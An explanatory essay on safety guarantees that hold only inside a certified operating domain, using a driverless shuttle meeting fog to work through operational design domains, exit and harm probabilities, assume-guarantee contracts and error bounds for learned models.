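# Safety guarantees that hold only inside a certified operating domain

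## What a guarantee limited to a region is, and where the idea comes from

A safety guarantee limited to a region is a claim that the probability of harm stays below a stated bound while a system remains in conditions where its developers have validated the model or the testing behind the claim. Engineers make such claims about automated vehicles and aircraft controllers, and some AI researchers want to make them about AI systems in general. The guarantee does not cover conditions outside the region, so developers need separate evidence about how likely the system is to leave the region and how likely it is to hurt someone if it does.

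A driverless shuttle carries passengers between a railway station and an office park. USDOT's *Low Speed Automated Shuttles* (2019) cites a count of more than 260 trials of such vehicles planned, running or finished by August 2018. They generally keep to 25 mph or less, and their makers intend them for protected and fairly simple surroundings. Suppose this shuttle's developer has run it for a very long time in daylight and dry weather, and has found about one collision per million hours. Then one morning fog covers the route during a trip.

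The developer's figure is still correct for daylight and dry weather, but it doesn't apply to the next ten minutes, when the shuttle will be driving in fog. The shuttle may slow down and get through safely using its radar, or its cameras may miss a pedestrian. *AVs and poor weather bad mix*, a trade-press article in ITS International, quotes a report's claim that fog limits a vision system much as it limits human eyesight. That is a reason to worry, but it can't be used to calculate a collision rate.

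Every model and test campaign has limits of this kind, because a model leaves things out and a campaign samples only some roads, seasons and traffic. In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance for the car industry from the University of York, Hawkins traces the limits to two sources. Sensors and perception software may fail to interpret the surroundings (cameras work badly when the sun is low), and the vehicle itself may not perform reliably (water or ice lengthens the stopping distance). He asks the developer to show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state.

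So the safety claim has two parts, a bound on harm inside the limits and a statement about leaving them. Hawkins's list covers how the system responds when it leaves the limits, but not how often that happens. The frequency matters because a detector and a safe stop that work 99 times in 100 may be good enough for a shuttle that meets fog once a year, but are much less reassuring on a route that meets it every week.

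### The vocabulary of automated driving

Most of the terms come from J3016, which the engineering association SAE International first issued in 2014 and revised in 2021 as *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) call it the prevalent taxonomy today, but also collect complaints that people outside engineering find it hard to follow.

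The central term is the *operational design domain* (ODD), which SAE International's *J3016* (2018) defines as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include restrictions on weather, place and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. *J3016* gives an example similar to our shuttle, a driverless vehicle designed to operate on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

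An operational design domain (ODD) is a set of conditions, and two ODDs can differ without either containing the other. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, a body that writes technical standards for vehicle development, contrasts a shuttle with a motorway system. The shuttle's ODD may include city streets with pedestrians and cyclists along a fixed route, while the motorway system may need a four-lane divided road and dry conditions, so neither could do the other's job.

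Three more terms describe what happens in and around the ODD. Their 2021 wording is clearer, and *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) is a technically equivalent text.

- The *dynamic driving task* is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, signalling. It leaves out strategic choices such as when to travel and where.
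- The *fallback* is the response to an exit from the ODD, or to a failure that stops the system from driving reliably. A human user may take over the driving or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition; an automated system does the latter.
- A *minimal risk condition* is a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The words "stable, stopped" are new in 2021; the 2018 edition had only "a condition".

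The levels differ in who must perform the fallback. A Level 3 system may signal a human to intervene, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds after the signal. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help. Our shuttle has to be Level 4 because nobody on board can intervene.

Under these definitions, the decision to send the shuttle out on a morning with a poor forecast is strategic and so falls outside the dynamic driving task, but it strongly affects the chance of meeting fog. A developer who studies only the driving software will miss this effect. ISO and SAE International also note that a system may operate outside its ODD for a while during the fallback. The manoeuvre meant to rescue the shuttle from fog therefore takes place in fog, so the collision rate for dry daylight does not apply to it.

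The word "minimal" also overstates the safety that the definition requires. Stopping in the current lane can count, even though a lorry could still hit a shuttle stopped there in fog. Regulators do not all use the SAE term. A May 2026 draft amendment to the UN regulation on automated driving, which appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with wording about fallback to a "mitigated" risk condition. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), in June a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, with common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles.

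### The domain as designed and the conditions on the road

An ODD is a design decision. AVSC (2020), an industry consortium on automated-vehicle safety, explains in its best practice for describing ODDs that the manufacturer sets the ODD based on technology, use and business model, and that third parties cannot fully determine it by testing. Because "designed to function" describes what the manufacturer intends, an ODD can include "light rain" whether the manufacturer has tested in light rain extensively or hardly at all.

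A guarantee's *certified region* is the set of states and conditions in which developers have validated the model or testing that the guarantee relies on. An operational design domain (ODD) is the best-known kind of certified region, but only the part of an ODD covered by that validation counts as certified.

An *exit* is the first moment at which the system or its surroundings are outside the certified region, whether or not anyone notices. Fog can cause an exit even if the shuttle stays where it is and nobody has broken a rule. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for UN guidance on operation outside the ODD, would replace "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions", which describes the fog case better.

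Some conditions are harder for a developer to anticipate than fog. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. If an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles safely without a test driver's intervention, they write, one can conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles in the same operating domain. But human drivers may start to behave more aggressively around such vehicles once they are used to them, and then the conclusion may no longer hold, even though the roads, weather and hours of service have not changed.

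A developer could add the behaviour of other drivers to the ODD, though it is not obvious what the shuttle would measure to check it. Hawkins warns that conditions missing from the description may never enter the assurance process, and that no published list of conditions is guaranteed to be complete.

*Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, a standard for describing operational design domains (ODDs), treats the ODD of a Level 5 vehicle as unlimited. The certified region is still limited, because the vehicle's developers will have tested it in only some places.

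### Guaranteed safe AI and learned world models

A proposal for AI systems well beyond vehicles has the same structure. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of safety-critical AI should have to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. They call a family of approaches with three components *guaranteed safe AI*. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it. A *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may be a full proof or a bound on the probability of a violation. For the shuttle, the world model would describe how the vehicle, its sensors and nearby pedestrians behave, the specification might forbid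 contact with a pedestrian, and the verifier would check whether the driving software satisfies that specification under the world model.

A guarantee "relative to the world model" holds only in the region where the model is accurate. Engineers who write a model by hand usually know its limits and can state them, for example "dry asphalt, below 25 mph". Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can hand-write a sufficiently accurate model of very complex systems such as human users or the world economy, and in such cases the model has to come from machine learning or some other automatic method. A model learned from data becomes unreliable somewhere beyond the data, but it doesn't come with a statement of where. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that many machine learning methods are prone to being confidently wrong in novel situations. A model trained on clear days may predict the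 shuttle's behaviour in fog as confidently as in sunshine, and a verifier that takes the prediction at face value will issue the same certificate for both.

In theory there is a cure. Bayesian induction keeps a whole distribution over possible models, and where the data are thin these models can disagree, so that the uncertainty shows. Exact Bayesian induction is typically too expensive to compute, and Dalrymple and colleagues place their hopes in approximations. They also expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations through its own use, and advise developers to *assume* that conditions will drift away from those of the training data. (Our shuttle, whatever else it does, does not make fog.)

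Proponents of world models argue that every strategy for safe AI rests on some assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is their reply to the objection that the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough. The argument seems right, and it is a good reason to have a world model, but it leaves open how often the assumptions fail.

### States, steps and probabilities

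We need only a few ideas from probability to discuss that question. The *state* is everything the model tracks at one moment. For the shuttle, this might include its position and speed, the people nearby and the visibility. A *step* is the model's unit of time, which might be a tenth of a second for a steering controller and an hour for a fleet's service record. The *horizon*, written T, is the number of steps, hours or miles that a claimed guarantee covers.

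A *probability per step* is the chance that something happens during one step, and it means little without the length of the step. A system with a one-in-a-million chance of failure per hour is far safer than one with the same chance per second.

Suppose a fleet of shuttles has run for a million hours in clear weather with one collision. Fog arrived 1,000 times, and on ten of those occasions a shuttle collided before it had stopped safely. For simplicity, we can treat these frequencies as the true probabilities.

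A *conditional probability*, written P(A | B) and read "the probability of A given B", is the probability of event A counted only over the cases in which event B holds. Given clear weather, the probability of a collision is one in a million per hour. Given that fog has arrived, it is one in a hundred per arrival. Neither number can be calculated from the other, and testing in clear weather gives only the first, yet ten of the fleet's eleven collisions followed the arrival of fog.

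The time horizon matters just as much. If fog has a one-in-a-thousand chance of arriving in each hour, the probability that it arrives at least once over 1,000 hours is about 63%.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example that uses the same ideas. If a proof shows that a system meets its specification in the world model for n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, then one should believe that the system will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the model goes wrong when fog arrives, with ε at one in a thousand and n at 1,000, this lower bound is about 37%, even if the proof is flawless. The bound is this low because it leaves out every case in which the system stays safe after the model fails. In the invented fleet, 99 fog arrivals in 100 end without a collision, but a developer can include those cases in a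 guarantee only with a separate bound on harm after an exit.

The last idea is the *Markov chain*, a list of states with the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step. These probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how the system got there. The fleet can be modeled as one with four states: clear weather, fog, safely stopped, and collision. In one hour, a shuttle in clear weather moves to fog with probability 0.001, moves to collision with probability 0.000001, and otherwise stays in clear weather. A shuttle in fog moves to collision with probability 0.01 and to safely stopped with probability 0.99. A calculation can end at either collision or safely stopped.

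In this chain, a shuttle that has run for 500 clear hours is exactly as likely to meet fog in the next hour as one that has just left the depot. In reality, fog is more likely at dawn and in some seasons. The standard fix is to include the hour and the season in the state, so that the present state again contains everything that matters for the next step. This makes the list of states longer, and somebody has to estimate the probabilities for each one.

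## Writing the guarantee down precisely

To add the risk in clear weather to the risk after fog arrives, a developer has to define when the first figure stops applying and the second starts. Two random times are enough. The *exit time*, E, is the first step at which the state lies outside the certified region, D. The *harm time*, H, is the first step at which harm, as the developer defines it, occurs. Either can be infinite, since many trips end without fog and most end without a collision.

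A *run* is one complete history of the system, and it ends at the first harm. If a shuttle collides in hour 40, the run doesn't include the fog that would have come in hour 60. If the shuttle leaves the region and hits someone within the same step, the harm counts as following the exit. Only the first exit in a run counts. When the fog lifts and the shuttle drives on, a new run begins from a new starting state.

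Xue (2024), in *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems*, similarly defines the exit probability as the probability that a system starting inside a set is outside it at some step up to the horizon. Checking only the final state would miss a shuttle that drove into fog at noon and out again at one. Xue therefore replaces the system with a copy that stops changing once it leaves the set. The copy is outside the set at the horizon exactly when the original was outside at some step up to then, so the exit probability depends only on the copy's state at the horizon.

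### Three statements about harm

"The shuttle is safe inside its region" can mean at least three things.

- *Harm given staying* is P(H ≤ T | E > T), the probability of harm within the horizon, counted only over runs that never leave the region.
- *Harm before exit* is P(H ≤ T and H < E), the probability, over all runs, that harm comes within the horizon and before any exit.
- *Next-step harm* is the probability of harm in the next step from a given state in D. A bound p on it has to hold for every such state.

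The invented fleet of the last section shows how much they can differ. Each clear hour brings fog with probability 0.001 and a collision with probability one in a million, which is the next-step harm. Multiplying that harm by 1,000 hours gives 0.001. Harm before exit over the same period is lower, about 0.00063, because most shuttles meet fog before the 1,000 hours are up and so have fewer clear hours in which to collide. Harm given staying is higher, about 0.0017, because a collision ends the run by convention. A shuttle that has collided can no longer meet fog, so collided shuttles are overrepresented among those that never met it. If the run continued after a collision, harm given staying would drop to about 0.001, so any report of it needs to state the convention used.

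The probability of harm given that a trip stays inside the domain also applies to a group of trips that nobody can identify in advance, since a trip may leave the domain in its last hour. It is useful for analyzing completed trips, for example to compare two versions of the driving software on trips that stayed in clear weather.

Harm before exit covers every run, which makes it the right figure for a total. Harm either comes before the exit or it doesn't, so

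P(H ≤ T) = P(H ≤ T and H < E) + P(E ≤ H ≤ T),

and a developer can bound the two terms separately. Xue's second problem has the same form. It asks for the probability that a system reaches a target set while staying inside a larger set until then. The mathematics works just as well when the target is somewhere nobody wants to go, and with collisions as the target, the answer is harm before exit.

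Next-step harm requires no forecast, so an engineer can check it one state at a time. A bound on it also gives a bound on harm before exit. If the chance of harm is at most p at each of T steps, the chance of harm before exit is at most p × T, even if the steps are not independent. For the fleet, this gives an upper bound of 0.001, which is somewhat pessimistic.

The multiplication is valid only if p holds at every state the run may reach, which is easy to overlook. The first theorem in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) gives a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee for any single state fixed in advance. Such a guarantee combines a bound on the probability of failure with a confidence that the bound is right, given that the data were only a sample. The theorem does not directly extend to several steps, because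 the states the system will pass through depend on chance, so they can't be fixed in advance. With 95% confidence at each of 1,000 states, about 50 of the bounds could be wrong, and the shuttle may well drive through those states.

The multiplication requires a *uniform bound*, one that holds from every state in the region. The same paper derives one. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) uses a uniform one-step result to build a guarantee over many steps, with the same (1 − ε)ᵏ form as in the last section.

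A test campaign usually supplies a weaker guarantee, an *averaged bound*, which holds only on average over the mix of conditions met in testing. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of machine-learning components, gives one guarantee for each situation and a separate overall guarantee that weights the situations by how often the system is expected to meet them. Suppose the shuttle has one collision per million hours in ordinary traffic and ten per million hours when a school lets out, which accounts for 5% of its hours. The overall rate is then 1.45 per million hours. If the shuttle moves to a route where school traffic accounts for half its hours, the rate rises to 5.5, although the shuttle and its region are unchanged.

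### One hour with a 1% chance of exit

Suppose a system has a 1% chance of leaving its certified domain in a given hour, and half of its exits end in harm. If it stays inside, the probability of harm is about 1 in 10,000.

Harm given staying is 0.0001. The total probability of harm is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.000099 + 0.005 ≈ 0.0051,

which is about fifty times larger. A buyer who has seen only the conditional figure will expect one harmful hour in 10,000 and get about 51.

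Making the system safer inside the region hardly reduces the total probability of harm. A tenfold improvement there lowers the total from 0.0051 to 0.0050, whereas halving the number of exits lowers it to 0.0026. The conditional figure also doesn't change when exits become more common. If the exit probability rises to 50%, harm given staying is still 0.0001, but one hour in four ends in harm.

The buyer would not have learned of the danger from the figure for harm before exit either. It falls from 0.000099 to 0.00005 as exits become more common, because the system spends fewer hours inside the domain, where it could do this harm. It is also by far the smaller of the two terms here.

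### Assume-guarantee contracts

*A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) describes how makers of cars and aircraft import whole subsystems from suppliers, and how everyone involved needs to know who is responsible for what. Engineers who buy parts from one another have a standard way to write conditional promises, called an *assume-guarantee contract*. It is a pair (A, G), where the assumption A describes how the component's surroundings will behave and the guarantee G describes what the component will do if they behave that way. For the shuttle, A could be "no fog" and G "no collision".

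A and G are both sets of runs. A component with the set of possible runs M satisfies the contract when M ∩ A ⊆ G, meaning that every run that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee. A run violates the contract only if it is in A but not in G. A run with fog and a collision is not in A, so it does not violate the shuttle's contract.

Adding probabilities doesn't change this. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) attaches a probability distribution to some of the inputs the component does not control, so that a customer can ask for a component that satisfies the contract in, say, 90% of runs. Runs that break the assumption still count as satisfying the contract. If the assumption in our one-hour example is that the system stays inside the domain, the system satisfies its contract with probability 0.9999. Raising the exit probability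 to 50% increases this slightly, to 0.99995, even though a quarter of all hours then end in harm.

Cimatti and Tonetta (2014), in *Contracts-refinement proof system for component-based embedded systems*, instead treat a contract as two separate requirements, one on the component and one on its environment. If the environment doesn't meet its requirement, the design as a whole is incorrect. This follows the older practice in software, where the caller of a function has to meet its preconditions and the function's provider has to deliver the result. Their running example is an aircraft's wheel brakes, which must respond within ten time units of the signal, provided that two redundant pedal signals always agree and the system never has more than one fault. Brakes that never respond after a second fault would satisfy a bare "if A, then G" contract, but Cimatti and Tonetta's reading also requires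 someone to show that there will be no second fault.

A guarantee limited to a region D assumes that the system is still in D. Nobody can promise that fog will never take the system out of D, so whoever gives the guarantee must instead show that the probability of leaving D is at most q. Without this bound, the guarantee may be true but useless to a passenger.

It is less obvious which component must keep the shuttle inside the region. Under Benveniste and colleagues' rules, a component's guarantees can cover only what it controls, and anything else can appear only as an assumption. The shuttle does not control fog, but the region also limits things it does control, such as its speed. The driving software can therefore break the assumption on which its own safety case depends, so the exit bound needs evidence about the vehicle as well as the weather. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee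 Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for language-model agents, makes one layer responsible for keeping the agent inside its operational design domain (ODD). The next layer may then assume that the agent stays there.

Contracts can also be compared: Benveniste and colleagues say that one contract dominates another if it assumes less and promises more. Cimatti and Tonetta criticise an earlier approach for letting designers "refine" a contract by assuming more. This is tempting because a shuttle developer who excludes rain, dusk and the end of the school day can promise much more about the remaining hours.

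### Two ways to treat an exit

Suppose a developer has an exit bound q over the horizon and a *harm-per-exit bound* r, an upper bound on the probability that an exit ends in harm. Then the total probability of harm is at most the probability of harm before exit plus q × r. A developer who has no value for r can set it to 1, which counts every exit as a failure.

The advantage of r = 1 is that it requires no evidence from outside the region, where evidence is scarcest. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this approach for systems that learn by trial and error. It trains a safety filter entirely inside a learned model of the world. The filter is designed to keep the system in situations that are safe *and* in which the model's prediction of the next state is sufficiently certain, so it can rule out harmless situations where the model is uncertain. The weakness is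 again that a learned model can be certain but wrong, so the paper claims that safety carries over to the real environment only to the extent that the model is accurate throughout the set where it is certain.

The less dangerous exits are, the more the simplification overstates the risk. In the one-hour example it raises the bound from 0.0051 to 0.0101, which many developers could accept. In the fleet, where only one arrival of fog in a hundred leads to a collision, it counts 1,001 failures per million hours instead of eleven collisions. No shuttle on a foggy route would pass such a test, however well it stopped, and its developer would get no credit for improving the stop.

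The alternative is to study what happens outside the certified domain. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) do this for automatic emergency braking, using *ScenicProver*, a tool for checking systems with learned components. Their car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera, and takes the median. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, at least two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate. Vin and colleagues prove this case and use simulation to test the other conditions.

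They combine the two kinds of evidence with the formula p₁ × P(A) + p₂ × (1 − P(A)), where p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of success when the assumption A holds, and p₂ is the corresponding bound when A fails. Their p's are probabilities of success, unlike our p, which bounds harm. With the numbers from the one-hour example, the formula gives 0.9999 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.9949, so the probability of failure is at most about 0.0051.

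The formula uses P(A), which Vin and colleagues acknowledge may be unknown. Their practical version samples driving situations from a program that describes the environment, counts those covered by the proof as successes, and simulates the rest. This avoids calculating P(A), but the resulting bound assumes that it rains as often as it does in the program. If the program produces rain too rarely, the bound will be too optimistic, and running more simulations won't reveal the mistake.

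It seems best to count exits as failures when the safety target can still be met that way, and to do the extra work only when it can't. The choice can differ between kinds of exit. The shuttle's developer might test the response to fog thoroughly enough to justify a small r, and keep r = 1 for exits that nobody has studied.

### A chain with a centre, an edge and an outside

The calculations below use an example in which the system can drift towards the limit of its region and come back. Suppose the developer has tested the shuttle with errors of up to half a metre in its estimated position. At the *centre* of the region the error is small, at the *edge* it is close to half a metre, and *outside* the region it is larger than any error tested.

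A shuttle at the centre stays there in the next step with probability 0.999 and moves to the edge with probability 0.001. A shuttle at the edge returns to the centre with probability 0.90, stays at the edge with probability 0.05, and goes outside with probability 0.05. The probability of harm per step is 1 in 10 million at the centre and 1 in 100,000 at the edge. We subtract these from the probabilities of staying, so the probabilities from each position still add up to 1.

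| From | To centre | To edge | To outside | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.9989999 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.0000001 |
| Edge | 0.90 | 0.04999 | 0.05 | 0.00001 |

The shuttle starts at the centre. Once it leaves the operating domain, the fallback takes over. The run then ends in harm with probability 0.01, and otherwise the shuttle stops safely.

The certified region includes the edge, where harm is a hundred times more likely than at the centre. A uniform p therefore has to be 1 in 100,000, although the shuttle will spend nearly all its time at the centre. The exit bound is harder to set, because the chance of leaving in one step is zero from the centre and one in twenty from the edge. The chain also leaves out fog and anything else that could take the shuttle straight from the centre to the outside.

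### What a complete claim contains

Short safety requirements tend to be incomplete. Hampus and Nyberg give a typical example in *Verifying Refinement of Probabilistic Contracts Using Timed Automata (With Proofs)*, where a system must have less than a 5% chance of becoming unsafe in 10,000 hours. This requirement specifies the harm, the time horizon and a bound on the probability, but not the system's starting state or operating conditions. A system with a 1-in-21 chance of becoming unsafe in its first hour and no chance afterwards would also satisfy it.

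The guarantee should specify the starting conditions with particular care. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, Dalrymple (2024) prefers a guarantee that covers an infinite family of plausible initial conditions to tests on a finite set of questions. For the shuttle, the initial conditions should include any state in which it resumes after a stop, because the next run begins there.

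A complete claim has the following parts.

- The region, with limits that somebody can measure, such as a position error of at most half a metre.
- The harm, in enough detail to settle whether a passenger's fall during hard braking counts.
- The horizon, in steps, hours or miles, and whether it applies to a trip, a vehicle or the whole fleet.
- The starting states.
- The inside-harm bound p per step, and whether it is uniform or averaged. In the chain, the uniform bound is 1 in 100,000.
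- The exit bound q, per step or over the horizon, with the causes of exit that it covers.
- The harm-per-exit bound r for a particular monitor and fallback. It has to cover everything up to the safe stop, even if the horizon ends first. In the chain it is 0.01.
- The confidence in each of p, q and r.

The chain needs no entry for confidence because we made up its probabilities, but a real developer estimates them from limited data. Vin and colleagues define 95% confidence to mean that if the whole procedure were repeated many times, at least 95% of the repetitions would produce a correct bound. They multiply the confidences of independent pieces of evidence, so if three bounds each have 95% confidence, the confidence that all three are correct is only about 86%. To reach 95% for all three, the developer needs about 98.3% for each. Dropping the assumption of independence lowers the 86% figure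 only slightly, since three 5% chances of error add up to at most 15%, which leaves at least 85%. But none of these percentages accounts for a fault in the simulator that produced the data.

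## Choosing the region and bounding harm inside it

A developer must be able to tell, while the shuttle is running, whether it is still inside its certified region. "No fog" is a poor limit because two people can disagree about whether the same haze counts as fog. "Visibility of at least 200 metres" works, as long as the shuttle carries an instrument that measures visibility. ASAM requires every attribute in its language for describing operational design domains (ODDs) to be measurable and verifiable, with a sharp boundary, so that any value is either inside or outside.

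The limits also have to cover every condition on which the evidence depends. Suppose the developer ran all the tests between April and September. The low winter sun can dazzle a camera even in clear weather, but a region with limits only on visibility, rain and speed would include a January afternoon. The bound would then extend to conditions that nobody has tested. To prevent this, the developer can add the sun's height to the limits, stop the service in winter, or test in January too.

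Some conditions, such as how aggressively other people drive, are too hard to measure to serve as limits of the domain. A change in them has to count as an exit from the domain that the shuttle may not detect, and it needs a separate estimate.

### Writing the region down

ISO 34503, the international standard for describing ODDs, sorts driving conditions into scenery (zones, junctions, lanes), environmental conditions (wind, rain, fog) and dynamic elements (the other traffic and the vehicle itself). It relies on ordinary language, which a test program can't check. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the standard's categories in Pkl, Apple's language for configuring software. Its template requires lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 metres, because lanes with trucks have to be wider than 2.6. The direction of travel has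 no default value, so an engineer has to choose left or right before the program can produce a description. The description can then be loaded directly into a simulator or turned into a tree diagram for human reviewers.

These checks catch contradictions and typing errors. They can't reveal whether anyone has tested the vehicle in a lane 2.8 metres wide.

Skoglund and colleagues write *restrictive* descriptions, which include only the listed conditions. A *permissive* description includes everything except the listed conditions, so it would include hail if nobody had thought to list it. The restrictive kind therefore seems better for a certified region, though it helps only with conditions that the underlying vocabulary can express. ASAM asks only that a description mark every attribute in the chosen vocabulary as inside or outside. If the vocabulary has no entry for driver behaviour, the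 shuttle still counts as inside the region however often people cut in front of it.

Another approach is to derive the region from recorded data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, argue that experts can often give the range of a single parameter but find it almost impossible to specify how parameters interact, for example when weather is involved. The obvious method, drawing the smallest convex shape around all the recorded points, can enclose too much. If the shuttle has driven fast on dry roads and slowly in heavy rain, the shape also contains medium speeds in medium rain, at which the shuttle may never have driven.

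Christensen and colleagues instead place a bell-shaped function αᵢ around each recorded point. It equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine the functions into one score,

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)),

and count a condition x as inside when its score reaches a threshold. If engineers know of points that belong outside, the algorithm narrows the bells around them until those points score well below the threshold. The same data always produce the same region, whatever their order, which should make a certifier's job easier.

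A developer who wants to bound harm should still be careful with this region. The threshold is set to limit how often the method wrongly excludes a legitimate condition, but for a safety guarantee, including a dangerous condition is the worse mistake. Christensen and colleagues prove that the region approaches the right volume under certain assumptions, but with finite data, the main protection against including too much is the set of known outside points. The method also merges repeated records, so a condition that the shuttle met once shapes the region as much as one it met 10,000 times, even though the developer knows far more about the risk in the second. A harm bound needs the visit counts, which Christensen and colleagues keep as separate evidence.

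Learned components cause a further problem, because a small change in the input of a deep neural network sometimes changes its output a great deal (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020, *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*). The network may therefore recognise a pedestrian in one street scene and miss a pedestrian in a boldly patterned coat in another, even if the two scenes match in every attribute of the ODD. Kaindl and Kramer propose borrowing the *applicability domain* from chemical risk assessment. A model may interpolate between its training examples inside this domain, where its error rates must stay below set thresholds, but it may not extrapolate outside it.

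The certified region of a shuttle with a learned camera system is the overlap between the shuttle's tested driving conditions and the camera system's applicability domain. Nobody can write down limits on images by hand, so a learned monitor usually has to detect unfamiliar images.

### A trusted domain around the training data

*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) shows how to calculate the region and an error bound together for a learned model of how a machine moves. An unknown function f gives the machine's true next state from its present state and the control applied, and g is a learned approximation of f. The aim is to bound the error f − g at points where there is no data.

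Knuth and colleagues bound the error using its *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how steep a function can be. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most L × d. They know the error exactly at each training point, so at a distance d from that point, it can have grown by at most L × d.

To cover the whole region, they take the worst case of each part. Let b be the largest gap, meaning the greatest distance from any point in the region to the nearest training point, and let e be the largest error at any training point. Then the model's error anywhere in the region is at most

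ε = L × b + e.

In their one-dimensional example, a straight line approximates a curve on the interval from −1 to 2. The constant L is 0.1919, the largest gap is 0.3633 and the largest training error is 0.1161, so the error bound is 0.1919 × 0.3633 + 0.1161 ≈ 0.186. Filling the gaps with more data would bring the bound down towards 0.116 but no further, because the remaining error comes from using a straight line.

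For larger problems, Knuth and colleagues build the region from balls of equal radius around the training points. They first discard points where the model fits unusually badly, which makes the region smaller and the bound tighter.

A planner that uses the learned model must keep its plans away from the region's edge, because the true system can miss a planned point by up to ε. In the one-dimensional example, a system that aims for 1.95 may end up as far out as 2.136, which is outside the region, where the error bound no longer applies. Knuth and colleagues therefore plan within a smaller inner region whose points all lie at least ε from the outside, so that a system that misses its target still lands in the full region. In the example, the inner region runs from −0.814 to 1.814.

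It could be hard to check whether a planned point lies in the inner region when the balls have many dimensions. But if L is below 1 and the radius r is larger than e / (1 − L), it is enough to find one training point within a distance of r − ε of the planned point. With the figures above, r would have to exceed about 0.144. When L is 1 or more, widening the balls can raise the error bound as fast as it adds room, and the algorithm reports failure.

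The errors could still add up over a long plan. To prevent this, the controller measures where the system really is at each step and chooses a control that would bring it exactly to the next planned point if the learned model were right. The model is wrong by at most ε, so the system lands within ε of that point, and the next step corrects the miss. If every obstacle is more than ε from the plan, the system can't hit one.

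This guarantee holds only if the machine has at least as many independent controls as state variables, which is true of a robot arm with a velocity command for each joint but not of a shuttle that can't move sideways. The true motion must also be deterministic, so the guarantee doesn't cover gusts of wind.

Knuth and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots. The first was a quadrotor drone with six state variables and nine million training points collected near hovering. The error bound was 0.134, and over 100 pairs of random starts and goals the drone never strayed more than about 0.01 from its plan. When a standard planner made the plans without the region, the drone strayed by 10.6 on average, even with the better of two models, one of them trained on extra data. The drone also flew 500 different plans around obstacles without a collision.

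The second robot was an arm with seven joints, which had to move from below a table to above it. None of its 20 plans led to a collision, whereas the arm hit the table when it used the standard planner. The largest deviation was 0.107, close to the bound of 0.111. For the drone, the bound was more than ten times too large, and a developer who lowered it based on the drone's results would have set it too low for the arm. The arm's obstacle check sampled random positions near the plan instead of covering all of them, so the proof did not guarantee that the arm would avoid collisions.

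### How much confidence the error bound deserves

L can't be calculated exactly because f is unknown. Knuth and colleagues sample many pairs of points, measure the slope of the error between each pair, and keep the steepest slope in each batch. The steepest sampled slope is normally lower than the true maximum, so they fit a distribution from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to the batch results. Their value for L is the estimated upper end of this distribution plus a safety margin. They choose the margin so that the value is high enough with probability ρ, which is 0.975 in their tests.

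The full method needs three such constants, one for the error and two for the learned model, and Knuth and colleagues put the overall confidence at ρ³, or about 92.7%. Multiplying is correct if the three estimates come from independent samples. If they share data, a developer can add up the three chances of error instead. This *union bound* gives a confidence of at least 1 − 3 × (1 − ρ), or 92.5%, which is only 0.2 percentage points lower. (For the two robots, part of the learned model was fixed in advance and its constant is exactly 1. With only two constants to estimate, the figures are about 95.1% and 95%.)

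A more serious problem is that 92.5% is far below the level of safety vehicles need. In theory, it is easy to raise by widening the margin, which is 1.96 standard errors for ρ = 0.975. A margin of about 5 standard errors would reduce the combined chance of a low estimate to one in a million. For the drone, this would raise L only from 0.216 to about 0.233.

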